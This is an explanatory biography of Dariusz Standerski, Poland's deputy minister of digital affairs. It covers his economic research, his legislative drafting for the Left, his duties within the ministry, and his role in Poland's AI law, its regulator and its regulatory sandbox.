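# Dariusz Standerski: career to Poland's deputy minister of digital affairs

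## Who is Dariusz Standerski, and what did he do before entering government?

Dariusz Standerski (born 1993) is a Polish economist and lawyer who has been secretary of state at the Ministry of Digital Affairs since 13 December 2023. He serves under Krzysztof Gawkowski, deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, and his responsibilities include artificial intelligence. Before joining the ministry, he worked at an economic think tank and on the parliamentary staff of the Left, for which he drafted bills while it was in opposition.

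A Polish minister's deputies are either secretaries of state, the senior rank, or undersecretaries of state, the junior one. In everyday speech, both are called deputy ministers. Women in Tech Summit's speaker biography, *Dariusz Standerski*, mistakenly gives his title as undersecretary. The official register entry, Instytut Pamięci Narodowej's *Dane osoby pełniącej funkcje publiczne*, lists him as secretary of state from his first day in office.

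The Left (Lewica) is an alliance with its own club in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Standerski sits on the National Board of its main party, the New Left (Nowa Lewica). The October 2023 election ended eight years of government by the right-wing Law and Justice party, and the Left then formed a coalition government with Donald Tusk's Civic Coalition and two centrist parties. That government took office on 13 December, and Standerski was appointed the same day.

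Much of his work since then concerns the EU AI Act, a regulation that sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems according to how risky the system is, and bans some uses outright. It applies in stages, and each member state has to set up authorities to enforce it. Poland did so in 2026 with its own AI law.

### Education and teaching

Most public information about Standerski's early career comes from short biographies in conference programmes, which he or his office presumably supplied. The official register lists his birthplace as Oborniki, a town north of Poznań, while Warsaw Security Forum's *Dariusz Standerski* lists it as Rożnowo, a village in the same commune. The biographies describe him as a lawyer, but none gives the university or year of his law degree.

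The University of Warsaw awarded Standerski a doctorate in economics and finance for a dissertation on the economy of communist Poland. His supervisor, Maciej Tymiński, had written on the communist party's role in regional economic management.

Standerski has also lectured at the university's Faculty of Economic Sciences, according to European Financial Congress' *Dariusz Standerski*. The Women in Tech Summit biography adds the law faculty and puts his academic experience at nearly a decade. It is also the only source for his jobs in local government, parliamentary research and public-sector consulting, and it gives no dates or employers for them.

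### The Kalecki Foundation and the Morawiecki plan

According to the conference biographies, Standerski was chief economist and a board member of the Kalecki Foundation from 2015 to 2023. He was at most 22 when he started. The foundation, a think tank named after the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, opened in Warsaw in 2014. According to Das Progressive Zentrum's *Kalecki Foundation* page, its main aim is to bring into Polish debate views on economic policy that have no place in mainstream macroeconomics.

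His most visible work there attacked the government's main economic programme, the Strategy for Responsible Development. Mateusz Morawiecki, who was then minister of development and became prime minister in December 2017, had put it forward to guide economic policy until 2030. Its key indicator was household disposable income per head, the money people have left to spend or save after taxes and transfers, which was to reach the EU average by 2030.

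In a 2016 report for the foundation, whose title translates as *Morawiecki's Plan: a Fiasco from the Start?*, Standerski calculated how fast Polish incomes would have to grow to meet that target. According to Krytyka Polityczna, a left-wing Polish magazine, he found that they would have to rise by 2.51 per cent a year to catch up if EU incomes stood still for 14 years. (This implies that Polish incomes started at roughly 70 per cent of the EU average.) But EU incomes had been growing by 2.1 per cent a year, so Poland would need growth of about 4.6 per cent every year until 2030, which Standerski likened to the growth of China and India.

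Krytyka Polityczna pointed out that disposable income tends to grow more slowly than GDP in good times, so GDP would have had to grow by more than 4.6 per cent. This makes the comparison more reasonable than it first seems, given that both countries were growing much faster than that. The report also compared the strategy with the government's own budget bill for 2017. The two documents had conflicting implications about whether the gap between wages and returns on capital would narrow or widen.

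Standerski (2017) took the argument further in *Ocena Strategii na rzecz Odpowiedzialnego Rozwoju jako nowego modelu rozwoju*, published in a journal of the Warsaw School of Economics. He asked whether the government could carry out the strategy and what effect it would have. He compared it with other economic plans since 1989, including the Sachs–Lipton plan, and tested its premises against figures from Poland's statistical office, the World Bank and the OECD.

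He gave the strategy some credit for being the first document to combine a full diagnosis with recommendations and concrete commitments. He also approved of how the ministry had handled the Business Constitution, a package of laws for entrepreneurs. The strategy set the aim, the ministry published draft provisions with an explanation, and the main bills went through ordinary consultation.

The objections are more serious. The strategy called for reindustrialisation, yet industry already produced more than 30 per cent of Polish GDP, a larger share than in the EU as a whole. Meeting the income target now required annual growth of 4.9 to 5 per cent, but Poland had managed 3.4 per cent in favourable conditions. The ministry had chosen its favoured industries by vague criteria and promised them helpful legislation, although statutes are supposed to set general and abstract rules. It had also withheld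 the opinions interested parties submitted during the consultation, so outsiders could not tell who had influenced the choice.

Some of the criticism is clearly a lawyer's. The cabinet adopted a short "plan" in February 2016 and the full strategy a year later, but never repealed the first resolution, so both were formally in force.

His broadest complaint was that the strategy made the state legislator, regulator, investor and entrepreneur at once, with flagship projects such as an electric car. He wrote that no economic policy since 1989 had been so statist. As an economist of the left, he did not oppose intervention as such, and he thought the aim of evening out regional differences was well chosen. But he thought a state that picks products and sectors has to be rational and know more than private investors, and that both conditions are hard to meet. He wanted the government to extend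 the strategy's horizon to at least 2040, hold a wide debate on the Polish model of capitalism, and then define a consistent role for the state.

Digital administration comes up only briefly, in a passage on a plan to unify government offices' computer systems under a national chief information officer. Standerski commented that the strategy announced many follow-up programmes but gave no dates for them.

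### Research on the communist economy

The rest of his academic work is about central planning in communist Poland. In *Activity of the Regional Polish United Workers' Party Apparatus in 1970–1989*, Standerski (2021) tested whether the regional offices of the ruling communist party withdrew from economic affairs in the 1980s. He studied the party's Warsaw Committee, using minutes from the state archive to count the economic items on its executive's agenda each year. He compared these counts with national income, investment and the number of economic laws in the official journal.

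The executive discussed fewer economic matters over time. In 1972 it discussed 37, which made up 53 per cent of its agenda. It discussed 26 in 1976, a year of price protests and economic crisis, and only 11 two years later. In 1982, after martial law had put soldiers in charge of key enterprises, it discussed 12, or 15 per cent of the agenda. The number rose to 20 in 1985 and fell to 8 in 1989.

Standerski also found that the committee had stopped responding to events. The logarithm of the yearly count correlated with national income and investment at between 0.62 and 0.71 from 1970 to 1978, but at between −0.21 and −0.11 from 1978 to 1989, which he read as no relation. The correlation with economic legislation was 0.42 up to 1980 and −0.66 afterwards, when the government was passing more economic laws while the Warsaw party talked about the economy less.

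He explained this with principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that has its own aims and usually knows more about the job. Local secretaries had supervised industry while there was investment money to compete for. Once the money ran out, they had little to gain, and instructions from the centre no longer had much effect on them.

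The simple counts are more convincing than the regression he added for 1971–1980:

ln(economic items) = 0.8 ln(investment) − 2.02 ln(national income) + 27.37

With national income held constant, a 1 per cent rise in investment was associated with 0.8 per cent more economic items. But the equation has two explanatory variables and only ten yearly observations, and neither coefficient is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Investment and national income moved so closely together in that decade that their effects are hard to separate. Minutes are also an imperfect measure of power. Standerski conceded that the secretaries' influence had probably moved into informal channels, and that his material could not settle the matter.

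Standerski's doctoral dissertation, *Relations in the power structure in the Soviet-type economy* (2023), widened the inquiry to the whole chain of command between 1970 and 1983, from the party and the Planning Commission through the government to the enterprises. It examined the difference between formal and real authority. He argued that factory directors and the heads of industrial associations treated the funds they received as wages rather than as commitments. They also sought small plans and large allocations and exploited knowing more than their superiors, so planning errors accumulated at every level. The university's repository dates the dissertation 31 August 2023, three and a half months before he entered government.

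He has continued to publish while in office. In *Działacze partyjni i lojalni eksperci* ("Party activists and loyal experts"), Standerski (2025) examined the 200 people who held economic posts in Polish governments between 1947 and 1989. Of these, 86 per cent belonged to the communist party, but only 17 people sat on its Politburo, as full or deputy members, while in government. Thirty-five per cent had trained as economists and 29.5 per cent as engineers, and a quarter held a doctorate or a higher academic title. He argues that the economic ministries did not belong to the top tier of power, and that the government therefore recruited "loyal experts" alongside party activists.

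Standerski's list of publications is short. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists only the 2017 and 2021 articles in its entry *Dariusz Standerski*.

### Drafting bills for the Left

According to the conference biographies, Standerski was director of legislation from 2019 to 2023 for the Left's parliamentary club, a formal group of like-minded deputies in the Sejm. Any fifteen deputies can introduce a bill, but they must attach a written justification covering its purpose, cost and compatibility with EU law. Few politicians write these documents themselves, and a director of legislation runs the staff who do. The job is to turn campaign promises into workable legal clauses, prepare amendments to other parties' bills, and notice when a proposal conflicts with the constitution or an existing statute.

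The biographies from the European Financial Congress and the Warsaw Security Forum credit him with more than 200 bills, including some on economic and social matters, but no independent count supports that figure. If all the bills date from his four years at the club, he produced about one a week, which is believable for the head of a drafting team but much less so for a single author.

Neither biography names any of the bills. Opposition bills carry the signatures of deputies but do not name the staff who drafted them, so none can be confidently attributed to Standerski. The think tank Klub Jagielloński (2023) sorted the opposition's bills from the start of the term to 31 May 2023 into twelve subject areas and looked separately at those from the five largest opposition groups, including the Left, but it did not classify bills by drafter.

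Two proposals from these years show what the club was working on, though nothing ties either to him personally. Radio Kielce reported on a New Left bill to help people who had lost out under the Polish Deal, a tax reform of January 2022. The Left complained that the reform had cut the take-home pay of some teachers, police officers and pensioners. In the same report, Andrzej Szejna, a regional leader of the party, protested that the government was keeping parliament from working on another of the Left's bills, on compulsory vaccination.

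Opposition bills often ended that way. The Left had won only 49 of the 460 seats in 2019, while Law and Justice and its allies had the majority. The speaker could also leave a bill waiting for a long time, in what Polish journalists call the Sejm's "freezer". The bills Standerski wrote in these years had little chance of becoming law.

Gawkowski chaired the club throughout. According to gov.pl's *Krzysztof Gawkowski*, he held the post from 2019 to 2023, sat on the Sejm committee for digitisation and new technologies, and became a vice-chairman of the New Left in 2021. Standerski had therefore already spent four years as chief drafter in a club led by his future minister. Their official biographies don't describe how closely they worked together.

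Standerski's earliest known work on digital policy is "Digital State. Strategy for Poland", which he co-wrote. His European Financial Congress biography calls it a programme, while his Warsaw Security Forum biography calls it a study. According to both, it surveys the state of digital technology in Poland, in the EU and internationally, then sets tasks and objectives for Poland. Neither biography lists those tasks or dates the work. In government he now coordinates a document of similar scope, the State Digitalisation Strategy, according to CYBERSEC's *Dariusz Standerski*, but it is unclear how much of the earlier text went into it.

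## How did he become deputy minister, and what is he responsible for?

### Appointment in December 2023

President Andrzej Duda appointed Gawkowski to both his government posts on 13 December 2023. The official gazette, Monitor Polski, published the decision as *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej o powołaniu w skład Rady Ministrów* (2023). Standerski took office the same day, at the age of 30.

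In Poland, the prime minister appoints secretaries of state on the proposal of the minister they will work for. Donald Tusk appointed three deputies at the Ministry of Funds and Regional Policy this way six days later, according to gov.pl's *Maciej Lasek, Jacek Protas and Jan Szyszko appointed as deputy ministers* (2023). So Gawkowski almost certainly proposed Standerski, and the most likely reason is their four years together at the Left's parliamentary club.

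The appointment attracted little comment. Polityka Insight's *Informator rządowy*, a guide to the new government current to 20 December 2023, profiles Gawkowski's career and describes him as a cybersecurity expert and co-author of the Left's digital programme, but gives only a name and rank for Standerski. The only other deputy on the ministry's page, Michał Gramatyka, was still awaiting his nomination, so Standerski was the sole deputy minister in post for at least a week.

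The coalition partners shared out the other posts. Gramatyka came from the centrist party Poland 2050, and Paweł Olszewski, who joined later, from Tusk's Civic Platform. Both sat in the Sejm. Rafał Rosiński also joined later, as undersecretary. The constitution lets members of parliament serve as secretaries of state but not as undersecretaries, so the senior rank often goes to politicians with seats. Standerski apparently received it without a seat, since none of his biographies mentions a term in parliament.

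Deputy ministers have no fixed term. When a group of parliamentary deputies asked about halving their number, Jan Grabiec (2024), head of the prime minister's office, replied that Tusk assessed all deputy ministers continuously and could dismiss them at any time.

The ministry they joined had existed from 2015 to 2020 and again from 2023. Polityka Insight expected Gawkowski to start with overdue EU law, including a copyright directive that Poland was almost three years late in adopting. He would also oversee spending on digital projects under the national recovery plan. Both tasks needed people who could draft and negotiate legislation, as Standerski had been doing for the Left.

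### How Gawkowski divided the work

Gawkowski first divided the ministry's work among his deputies on 28 December 2023. He amended that order four times and then replaced it on 2 August 2024 with Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 23 Ministra Cyfryzacji w sprawie zakresu czynności Kierownictwa Ministerstwa Cyfryzacji* (2024). (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji is the ministry's Polish name.)

| Deputy | Rank | Units he supervised | His stand-in |
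|---|---|---|---|
| Dariusz Standerski | Secretary of state | Research and Innovation; Legal; Projects and Strategy; Digital Transformation | Olszewski |
| Paweł Olszewski | Secretary of state | Cybersecurity; Centre for the Development of Digital Competences | Gramatyka |
| Michał Gramatyka | Secretary of state | Telecommunications; Data Management | Rosiński |
| Rafał Rosiński | Undersecretary of state | GovTech Polska | Standerski |

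Standerski was responsible for four of the nine units, but his other powers did more to set him apart. He was the only deputy Gawkowski named as his stand-in. When the minister was away or unable to act, Standerski coordinated the work of the other deputies and the director general, who runs the ministry's staff. He could also authorise lawyers to represent the minister in court and sign legal acts for publication in the official journals. Three of the four deputies held the same rank, so these powers made Standerski first among equals. His role as stand-in also kept the ministry under the Left's control when Gawkowski was absent.

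His second power was to coordinate the ministry's replies to formal questions from deputies and senators, although each deputy minister answered those in his own field. He had been signing such replies before the August order. In one, Standerski (2024) told the deputy Daniel Milewski, who had asked how the ministry would end the piecemeal digitalisation of public offices, that it was working on an amendment to the law on public-sector IT. Parliament passed the amendment a year later.

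Third, he signed the letters sending the ministry's draft documents to other ministries, to public consultation, and to the cabinet and its committees. The order lists this separately from his duties as stand-in, so he could apparently do it even when Gawkowski was in the office.

Gawkowski also gave him seats on two committees outside the ministry. On the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers, senior officials review bills and try to settle disputes between ministries before the bills go to the cabinet. The Committee for European Affairs agrees on Poland's positions on EU business. He represented the minister there, with Rosiński as his substitute.

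Together, these powers covered nearly the whole route of a government bill. A bill on digital matters had to go through the Legal Department, which Standerski supervised. He signed the letter that opened consultation, and he sat on the committee that cleared the text for the cabinet. Once the bill reached the Sejm, he coordinated the ministry's dealings with deputies. He could therefore speed up or slow down legislation in his colleagues' fields, although the order gave him no authority over their departments while Gawkowski was present. Disputes over who was responsible for what went to the minister.

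Under the 2024 order, only the minister, Gawkowski, could attend cabinet meetings, ask the prime minister to appoint or dismiss someone, or change what the ministry's budget was spent on. He personally supervised the budget office, the Department of International Cooperation and several outside bodies, including the telecommunications regulator, the research institute NASK and the Central Informatics Centre. Standerski's biographies list government apps among his responsibilities, but the Centre, which builds the best-known one, mObywatel, answered to Gawkowski.

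### Poland's presidency of the EU Council

The same order prepared the ministry for the first half of 2025, when Poland held the rotating six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate and adopt EU laws. The country holding the presidency chairs most Council meetings, decides which proposals to push, looks for compromises, and negotiates final texts with the European Parliament on behalf of all the governments. It cannot propose laws, which is the European Commission's job.

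Each deputy minister oversaw the presidency work of his own departments. Standerski coordinated the programme and the legislation across the ministry, while Rosiński handled the organisation. Standerski set priorities among the digital files and kept the Polish negotiators' positions consistent with one another. His seat on the Committee for European Affairs let him clear those positions with other ministries.

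The clearest results were in cybersecurity. EU ministers meeting in Warsaw in March 2025 endorsed the Warsaw Call, a declaration on closer cooperation against cyber threats. On 6 June the Council adopted a cyber crisis blueprint, a non-binding recommendation on what national and EU bodies should do in a large-scale attack. Cybersecurity was Olszewski's field, and Standerski probably contributed more to coordinating these measures than to their content.

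He has stayed involved in EU negotiations since then. In September 2026 he spoke for Poland about talks on simplifying the EU's digital rules. naTemat's *Nie 50 nowych artykułów, a 50 mld euro* described the talks as deadlocked. Poland was looking for allies among the other governments.

### The Committee on Digitalisation

Standerski's most visible role within the government is on the Committee on Digitalisation (Komitet do spraw Cyfryzacji), which reviews public IT projects and checks other ministries' bills for their effect on government systems. The committee's own documents list him as vice-chair, and he runs its meetings. CYBERSEC's 2026 biography incorrectly calls him the chair. Under the rules of the committee's predecessor, the digital minister was chair and named one of his deputies as vice-chair, and the new committee appears to work the same way.

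He was already vice-chair of the predecessor committee, which had only a prime minister's order as its legal basis and gave opinions on IT projects worth more than 5 million zlotys. In August 2025 he signed *Decyzja nr 3/2025 Przewodniczącego Komitetu Rady Ministrów do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2025), which set up a task force on digital skills. Half the population lacked basic digital skills in 2024, and the government wanted 80 per cent to have them by 2030.

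By then parliament had passed the amendment he had mentioned to Milewski, published as Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o informatyzacji działalności podmiotów realizujących zadania publiczne* (2025). It gave the committee a statutory basis, obliged the cabinet to adopt a ten-year digitalisation strategy, and required every ministry to appoint an official to coordinate its part of the strategy. The drafters wanted public IT projects to need a positive opinion from the committee before they could be carried out and paid for with public money. This power to block funding would give the committee far more influence over other ministries than a purely advisory role.

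The new committee first met on 3 October 2025, for two hours at the prime minister's office. According to Komitet do spraw Cyfryzacji's *Protokół ustaleń nr 1/2025 z posiedzenia Komitetu do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2025), Standerski opened the meeting by announcing a new chapter in how Poland manages digitalisation. The rest was mostly routine. The committee could not yet adopt its rules of procedure because the Government Legislation Centre, which checks the wording of legal acts, found that the draft did not fit the new statute.

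The longest discussion was about a bill on products containing asbestos, which came before the committee because it involves a public database. The data protection authority wanted a more precise provision on personal data, and Standerski confirmed that the bill's sponsors would look at this before the next stage. The social insurance institution wanted an estimate of compensation costs, though its representative accepted that this was outside the committee's remit. The committee approved the bill with changes and passed it to the Standing Committee, where Standerski also had a seat under the 2024 order.

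His one recorded question that day was about a project to help local authorities open up their data. He asked how many authorities it would reach. The official presenting it replied that the ministry planned to train 2,000 local government employees, but did not say how many authorities they would come from. The committee approved the project.

Standerski's main concern was speed. He encouraged ministries to settle problems informally before submitting a project, so that papers would not keep going back and forth. Uncontested projects would be agreed by correspondence, leaving meetings for those that had drawn objections. This probably explains why the committee meets so rarely. Komitet do spraw Cyfryzacji again recorded him presiding as vice-chair on 29 June 2026, at only its third session that year. *Protokół ustaleń nr 1/2026 z posiedzenia Komitetu do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2026) lists model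 contract clauses for public bodies that buy or develop AI systems as the first agenda item at the year's first session, in February.

The 2025 law passed the old committee's unfinished tasks to the new one, so Standerski had to set up the task forces again. On 28 October 2025 he signed Komitet do spraw Cyfryzacji's *Decyzja nr 5/2025 Przewodniczącego Komitetu do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2025), which re-created the digital skills group he had founded ten weeks earlier. A further decision did the same for a breakthrough technologies group dating from May 2024, according to the reasons Komitet do spraw Cyfryzacji gave for it. Tusk formally abolished the old committee only on 29 June 2026, almost nine months after its successor began meeting, through Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 38 w sprawie zniesienia Komitetu Rady Ministrów do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2026).

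### The portfolio since 2024

The August 2024 order divides the ministry by department and does not mention artificial intelligence. Standerski presumably took it on through the Department of Research and Innovation. His biographies describe his work by topic. In 2025 Warsaw Security Forum listed his responsibilities as artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, EU digital policy, applications and internet governance.

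The 2026 CYBERSEC biography describes a broader role that includes developing government systems and registers and coordinating the State Digitalisation Strategy. It also lists him as chair of a working group on digital health care, and is the only source for that post. Some of the difference is in wording more than duties, since he had supervised the Department of Projects and Strategy, which prepared the strategy, since at least August 2024. His responsibility for registers appears to be new, but it is hard to be sure without a formal order.

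It is unclear whether Gawkowski has replaced the 2024 order. The ministry's organisational rules of September 2024, published on gov.pl, leave the deputies' duties to a separate order. His May 2026 amendment to those rules, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 8 zmieniające zarządzenie w sprawie regulaminu organizacyjnego Ministerstwa Cyfryzacji* (2026), did not redistribute the work. He had probably already updated the order at least in part, because Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Biura i departamenty*, a list of the ministry's units from late 2025, includes an Office for Security, Control and Supervision that does not appear in the 2024 order.

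The 2024 division of responsibilities seems to have largely held. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), the February 2026 impact assessment for the State Digitalisation Strategy, named Standerski as the person responsible. A similar form that the ministry completed on 31 July 2026 named Olszewski for the digital skills programme, as the 2024 division would suggest. Gramatyka was still a deputy minister that August, when Money.pl's *Wielki wyciek danych milionów Polaków. Wiceminister spytany o "jakiegoś Hindusa"* (2026) reported his comments on a large leak of personal data.

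The deputies do work in one another's fields. In July 2025, an association of Polish counties received a reply signed by Rosiński (2025) about cybersecurity in local government, which was Olszewski's subject. The reference number points to the Department of Projects and Strategy, which was Standerski's responsibility. Rosiński may have been standing in for a colleague during the summer, since the 2024 order sets out a chain of substitutes.

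Standerski was still in office on 20 November 2026, when Interia Biznes' *Fałszywe reklamy pod lupą rządu. Brzoska stawia warunek* reported that he had promised rules against online fraud before the end of the parliamentary term.

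## What has he done and said on artificial intelligence?

Standerski's main project in this field has been the Polish AI law, which set up a regulator to enforce the EU AI Act. He has also argued for changes to the Act, and he is responsible for deploying a Polish-language AI model in government offices.

### The Polish AI law

The AI Act binds Polish firms directly, so Poland needed its own law only to settle who would enforce it and how. The ministry had released a draft for comment by November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force. Standerski supervised the Legal Department and the Research and Innovation Department, whose director reportedly worked on the bill. It is unclear which provisions were Standerski's own.

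The EU gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Poland missed that deadline by more than a year. In July 2025, after the ministry's consultation, PIIT (2025), the chamber of Polish IT and telecommunications companies, counted 32 of its proposals among the accepted changes, including one that restored a deleted rule on appointing the regulator's head. The bill reached the Sejm's digital affairs committee only on 29 April 2026, according to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026).

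The committee considered the bill at two meetings in May, and the Sejm passed it on 11 June. *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026), in the daily Rzeczpospolita, reported 421 votes for, 3 against and 18 abstentions. The final act is dated 3 July. President Karol Nawrocki announced on 24 July that he had signed it, and most of it took effect on 11 August.

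The bill therefore spent at least 17 months with the government and less than three with parliament and the president. The ministry does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. Consultation can explain only part of it, because the results came out nine months before the bill reached the Sejm.

Because of the delay, Poland had no AI regulator to enforce the AI Act's first bans, which had applied since February 2025. Even after 11 August, the law came into force in stages to leave time to set up the regulator. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026), the rules on inspections, complaints and fines took effect only at the end of October, almost fifteen months after the EU deadline.

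### The AI Commission

The new regulator is the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, or KRiBSI. The Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the version of the law that went to the Senate in June, gives it seven members. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and the chair appoints two deputies after an open competition. The competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecommunications regulator each name one member.

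The AI Commission checks whether firms and public bodies comply with the AI Act, and it can issue binding decisions and impose fines. Ministers must send it their draft laws and policies on AI for an opinion. It can also give courts its view in cases about AI. It has no authority over national defence or the secret services.

Anyone who thinks an AI system has broken the rules can complain. The complainant identifies the system, sets out the facts and explains why they amount to a breach. The AI Commission then has to issue a decision, which the parties can challenge in Warsaw's Court of Competition and Consumer Protection.

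Firms can also ask for an individual opinion on how the rules apply to a system they use or plan to build. The firm pays 150 złotys (about €35), describes the case and gives its own legal assessment. The AI Commission has 30 days to reply, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the firm's assessment legally counts as the official opinion. The opinion binds the AI Commission and any authority it consulted. The AI Commission can correct the opinion later, but a firm cannot be put at a disadvantage for having followed it before the correction.

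Gabriela Bar, a lawyer who specialises in new technologies, told Rzeczpospolita that this could be one of the law's most practical tools. The AI Commission will publish the opinions without names so other firms can learn from them. Under the rule on missed deadlines, however, an understaffed regulator could approve a firm's mistaken reading of the Act simply by not answering in time.

Critics of the bill concentrated on who would sit on the AI Commission. *Stanowisko ws. projektu Ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), a joint position of the Polish foundations Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat, welcomed the new body but warned that it might have too few people who know how to develop AI. In February 2025, PIIT (2025) doubted that unpaid members sent by other authorities could be independent or keep up with the technology, and expected them to be advisers at best. The ministry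 kept the mixed membership. The law requires the chair and deputies, but not the other four members, to have a significant record in AI.

Those four matter more than PIIT expected, at least at first. The AI Commission needs five members present to pass a resolution, and without deputies it has exactly five, so under the ordinary rules a single absence prevents it from passing any. The panel that selects the deputies includes a representative of a new advisory council on AI, which the Commission has to set up first.

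One objection was followed by a matching change to the bill, which had given Poland's human rights commissioner a representative on the selection panel. On 3 June 2026 the commissioner's office objected that this was hard to reconcile with its constitutional independence (RPO, 2026). The version passed eight days later gave the commissioner no seat on the panel.

The ministry was firmer with those who wanted stronger protection for citizens. In its replies to comments on the draft, published on gov.pl, it refused to add duties beyond those in the AI Act because it thought they would burden citizens and businesses needlessly. It also postponed the question of how people would obtain an explanation when an official or company used high-risk AI to make a decision about them.

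### How a firm gets into the sandbox

Standerski has promoted the sandbox more than any other part of the law. It lets firms and public bodies test AI systems under the regulator's supervision, with some duties relaxed. He described the procedure in a May interview in Rzeczpospolita, *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026), and added details in July in the same newspaper's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026).

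Suppose a small company has written software that ranks job applicants, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The company waits for the AI Commission to open a competition and publish the conditions. In its application, it describes the system in technical terms, explains the product, and states how and how widely it plans to use it. The AI Commission scores each part and admits the highest-scoring applicants, up to a set number of places.

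Once admitted, the company gets access to computing power and tests the software in controlled conditions. It is exempt from some of the usual documentation and reporting duties, and as a small firm it pays nothing. If it tests the software on real applicants' personal data, the data protection authority has to be involved. Under the AI Act, the company will not face fines for breaking the Act as long as it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any harm to other people. At the end, it receives a report it can use as evidence that the software complies.

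The relief from paperwork would help this company little at first, because the AI omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Until then, the main benefits would be computing power and advice.

The ministry had considered a six-month pilot with only some of these services, but dropped the idea because it would not have given firms full support. Standerski promised that all the services would be available from the start. On 27 July he said that the sandbox would be ready in three to four months, according to Bankier.pl's *AI pod kontrolą państwa. Powstanie pierwsza taka piaskownica regulacyjna w UE* (2026). That deadline, late November at the latest, was ambitious. The AI Commission had to set the terms of the competition but was not due to hold its first meeting until November, and a government agency began looking for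 a contractor to build the online portal and test environment only in August. It is unclear whether the sandbox opened on time.

Headlines in Bankier.pl and Interia Biznes (*Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI. Powstanie pierwsza w UE piaskownica regulacyjna*, 2026) called Poland's AI sandbox the first in the EU. As worded, the claim is wrong, because Spain created an AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023 and had chosen twelve systems for it by spring 2025. The Polish sandbox might still be first in some narrower sense, since Spain's predates the AI Act's entry into force, but the headlines didn't make that distinction. It is also unclear whether the claim came from Standerski.

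Paula Skrzypecka, another technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that she had never come across a project that really took off thanks to a sandbox. She thought companies making ordinary business products would learn more from customers, though a sandbox could help a company building a system for the public sector get to know the officials and their procedures. Standerski's decision to skip the pilot does not address her doubts, which apply even to a complete service.

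### His views on EU regulation

Standerski gave his fullest account of his views on AI in the May interview with Rzeczpospolita, shortly after EU negotiators agreed on the AI omnibus. He said Poland was pleased with the deal, but he did not accept that it simplified much. In his view, it mostly delayed existing rules and added a few new ones.

He supported the delay because the European Commission had not yet issued the standards and guidelines it had promised. He argued that firms could not be expected to comply fully with complicated duties without clear technical rules and interpretations. The delay would also give local authorities and government offices time to prepare. He stressed that nobody was abandoning the AI Act and advised firms to check straight away whether it covered their systems.

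His argument is reasonable. The Commission had missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and a company that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its product. But the delay also means that people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for the Act's protection. Poland was also in a poor position to complain about lateness, since it was then nine months late in naming its own regulator.

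He also backed the omnibus's two new bans, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and the other on systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. He called the bans necessary and good, but said they were not simplifications either.

Another part of the deal exempted machinery from some of the AI Act's rules to avoid duplicating duties. Standerski thought this left a wider problem unsolved, which was how EU law handles conflicts between provisions. Polish law has clear rules for such conflicts: the specific provision overrides the general, the later overrides the earlier, and the higher-ranking overrides the lower. He said EU law does not work that way, but this is overstated, since EU courts also let specific provisions override general ones. He was happier with the planned European sandbox, which would link the national ones and which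 Poland had requested for months.

Standerski wanted the AI Commission to put supporting development before inspection in its everyday contact with the market, with the sandbox and individual opinions as its main tools. The regulator's name also puts development before security, but the law does not rank the two.

By September he had taken a sharper tone towards Brussels, now over the wider digital omnibus, the stalled plan to simplify the EU's other digital rules. naTemat reported that at the Economic Forum in Karpacz he predicted the omnibus would be cosmetic at most and accused the EU of being afraid of the word "deregulation". Poland and its allies had blocked provisions they disliked, but he expected more from technology than from redrafting the rules. With a digital wallet for businesses, a firm could meet its reporting duties automatically using data from public registers. naTemat's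 headline quoted him as wanting "not 50 new articles, but 50 billion euros", presumably a call for investment instead of legislation.

He can express these views more formally as Poland's representative on the European AI Board, where member states advise the European Commission on applying the AI Act consistently. CYBERSEC's 2026 biography is the only source for this role. The Polish law requires the AI Commission to take the Board's recommendations into account in its individual opinions, so he has some indirect influence on how the regulator interprets the Act.

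Standerski is not known to have spoken publicly about the risks of highly advanced AI.

### The choice of Pamela Krzypkowska

Parliament chose the AI Commission's first chair in September 2026. On 10 September the Polish transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations asked the speakers of both chambers to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing (*Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). The Senate held a hearing five days later, but there was only one candidate.

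Pamela Krzypkowska, a computer scientist who had also studied philosophy, was the only candidate to head the AI commission. Włodzimierz Czarzasty, the speaker of the Sejm and a leader of Standerski's party, nominated her. Only the speaker or a group of at least 35 deputies could nominate candidates. Wirtualnemedia.pl's *To jedyna kandydatka na szefową komisji ds. AI. Pracowała m.in. w Microsofcie* (2026) reported that Robert Kroplewski, a lawyer who had advised a previous digital minister, had also asked Czarzasty to consider him but received no reply.

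Krzypkowska had worked under Standerski, who supervised the ministry's Research and Innovation Department from August 2024 at the latest. She joined the ministry in August 2023, before the change of government, and ran the department from February 2024 to April 2026. In June 2026 she moved to GovTech, a unit that was Rosiński's responsibility under the 2024 order. According to press reports, she also helped draft the provisions that created the AI Commission.

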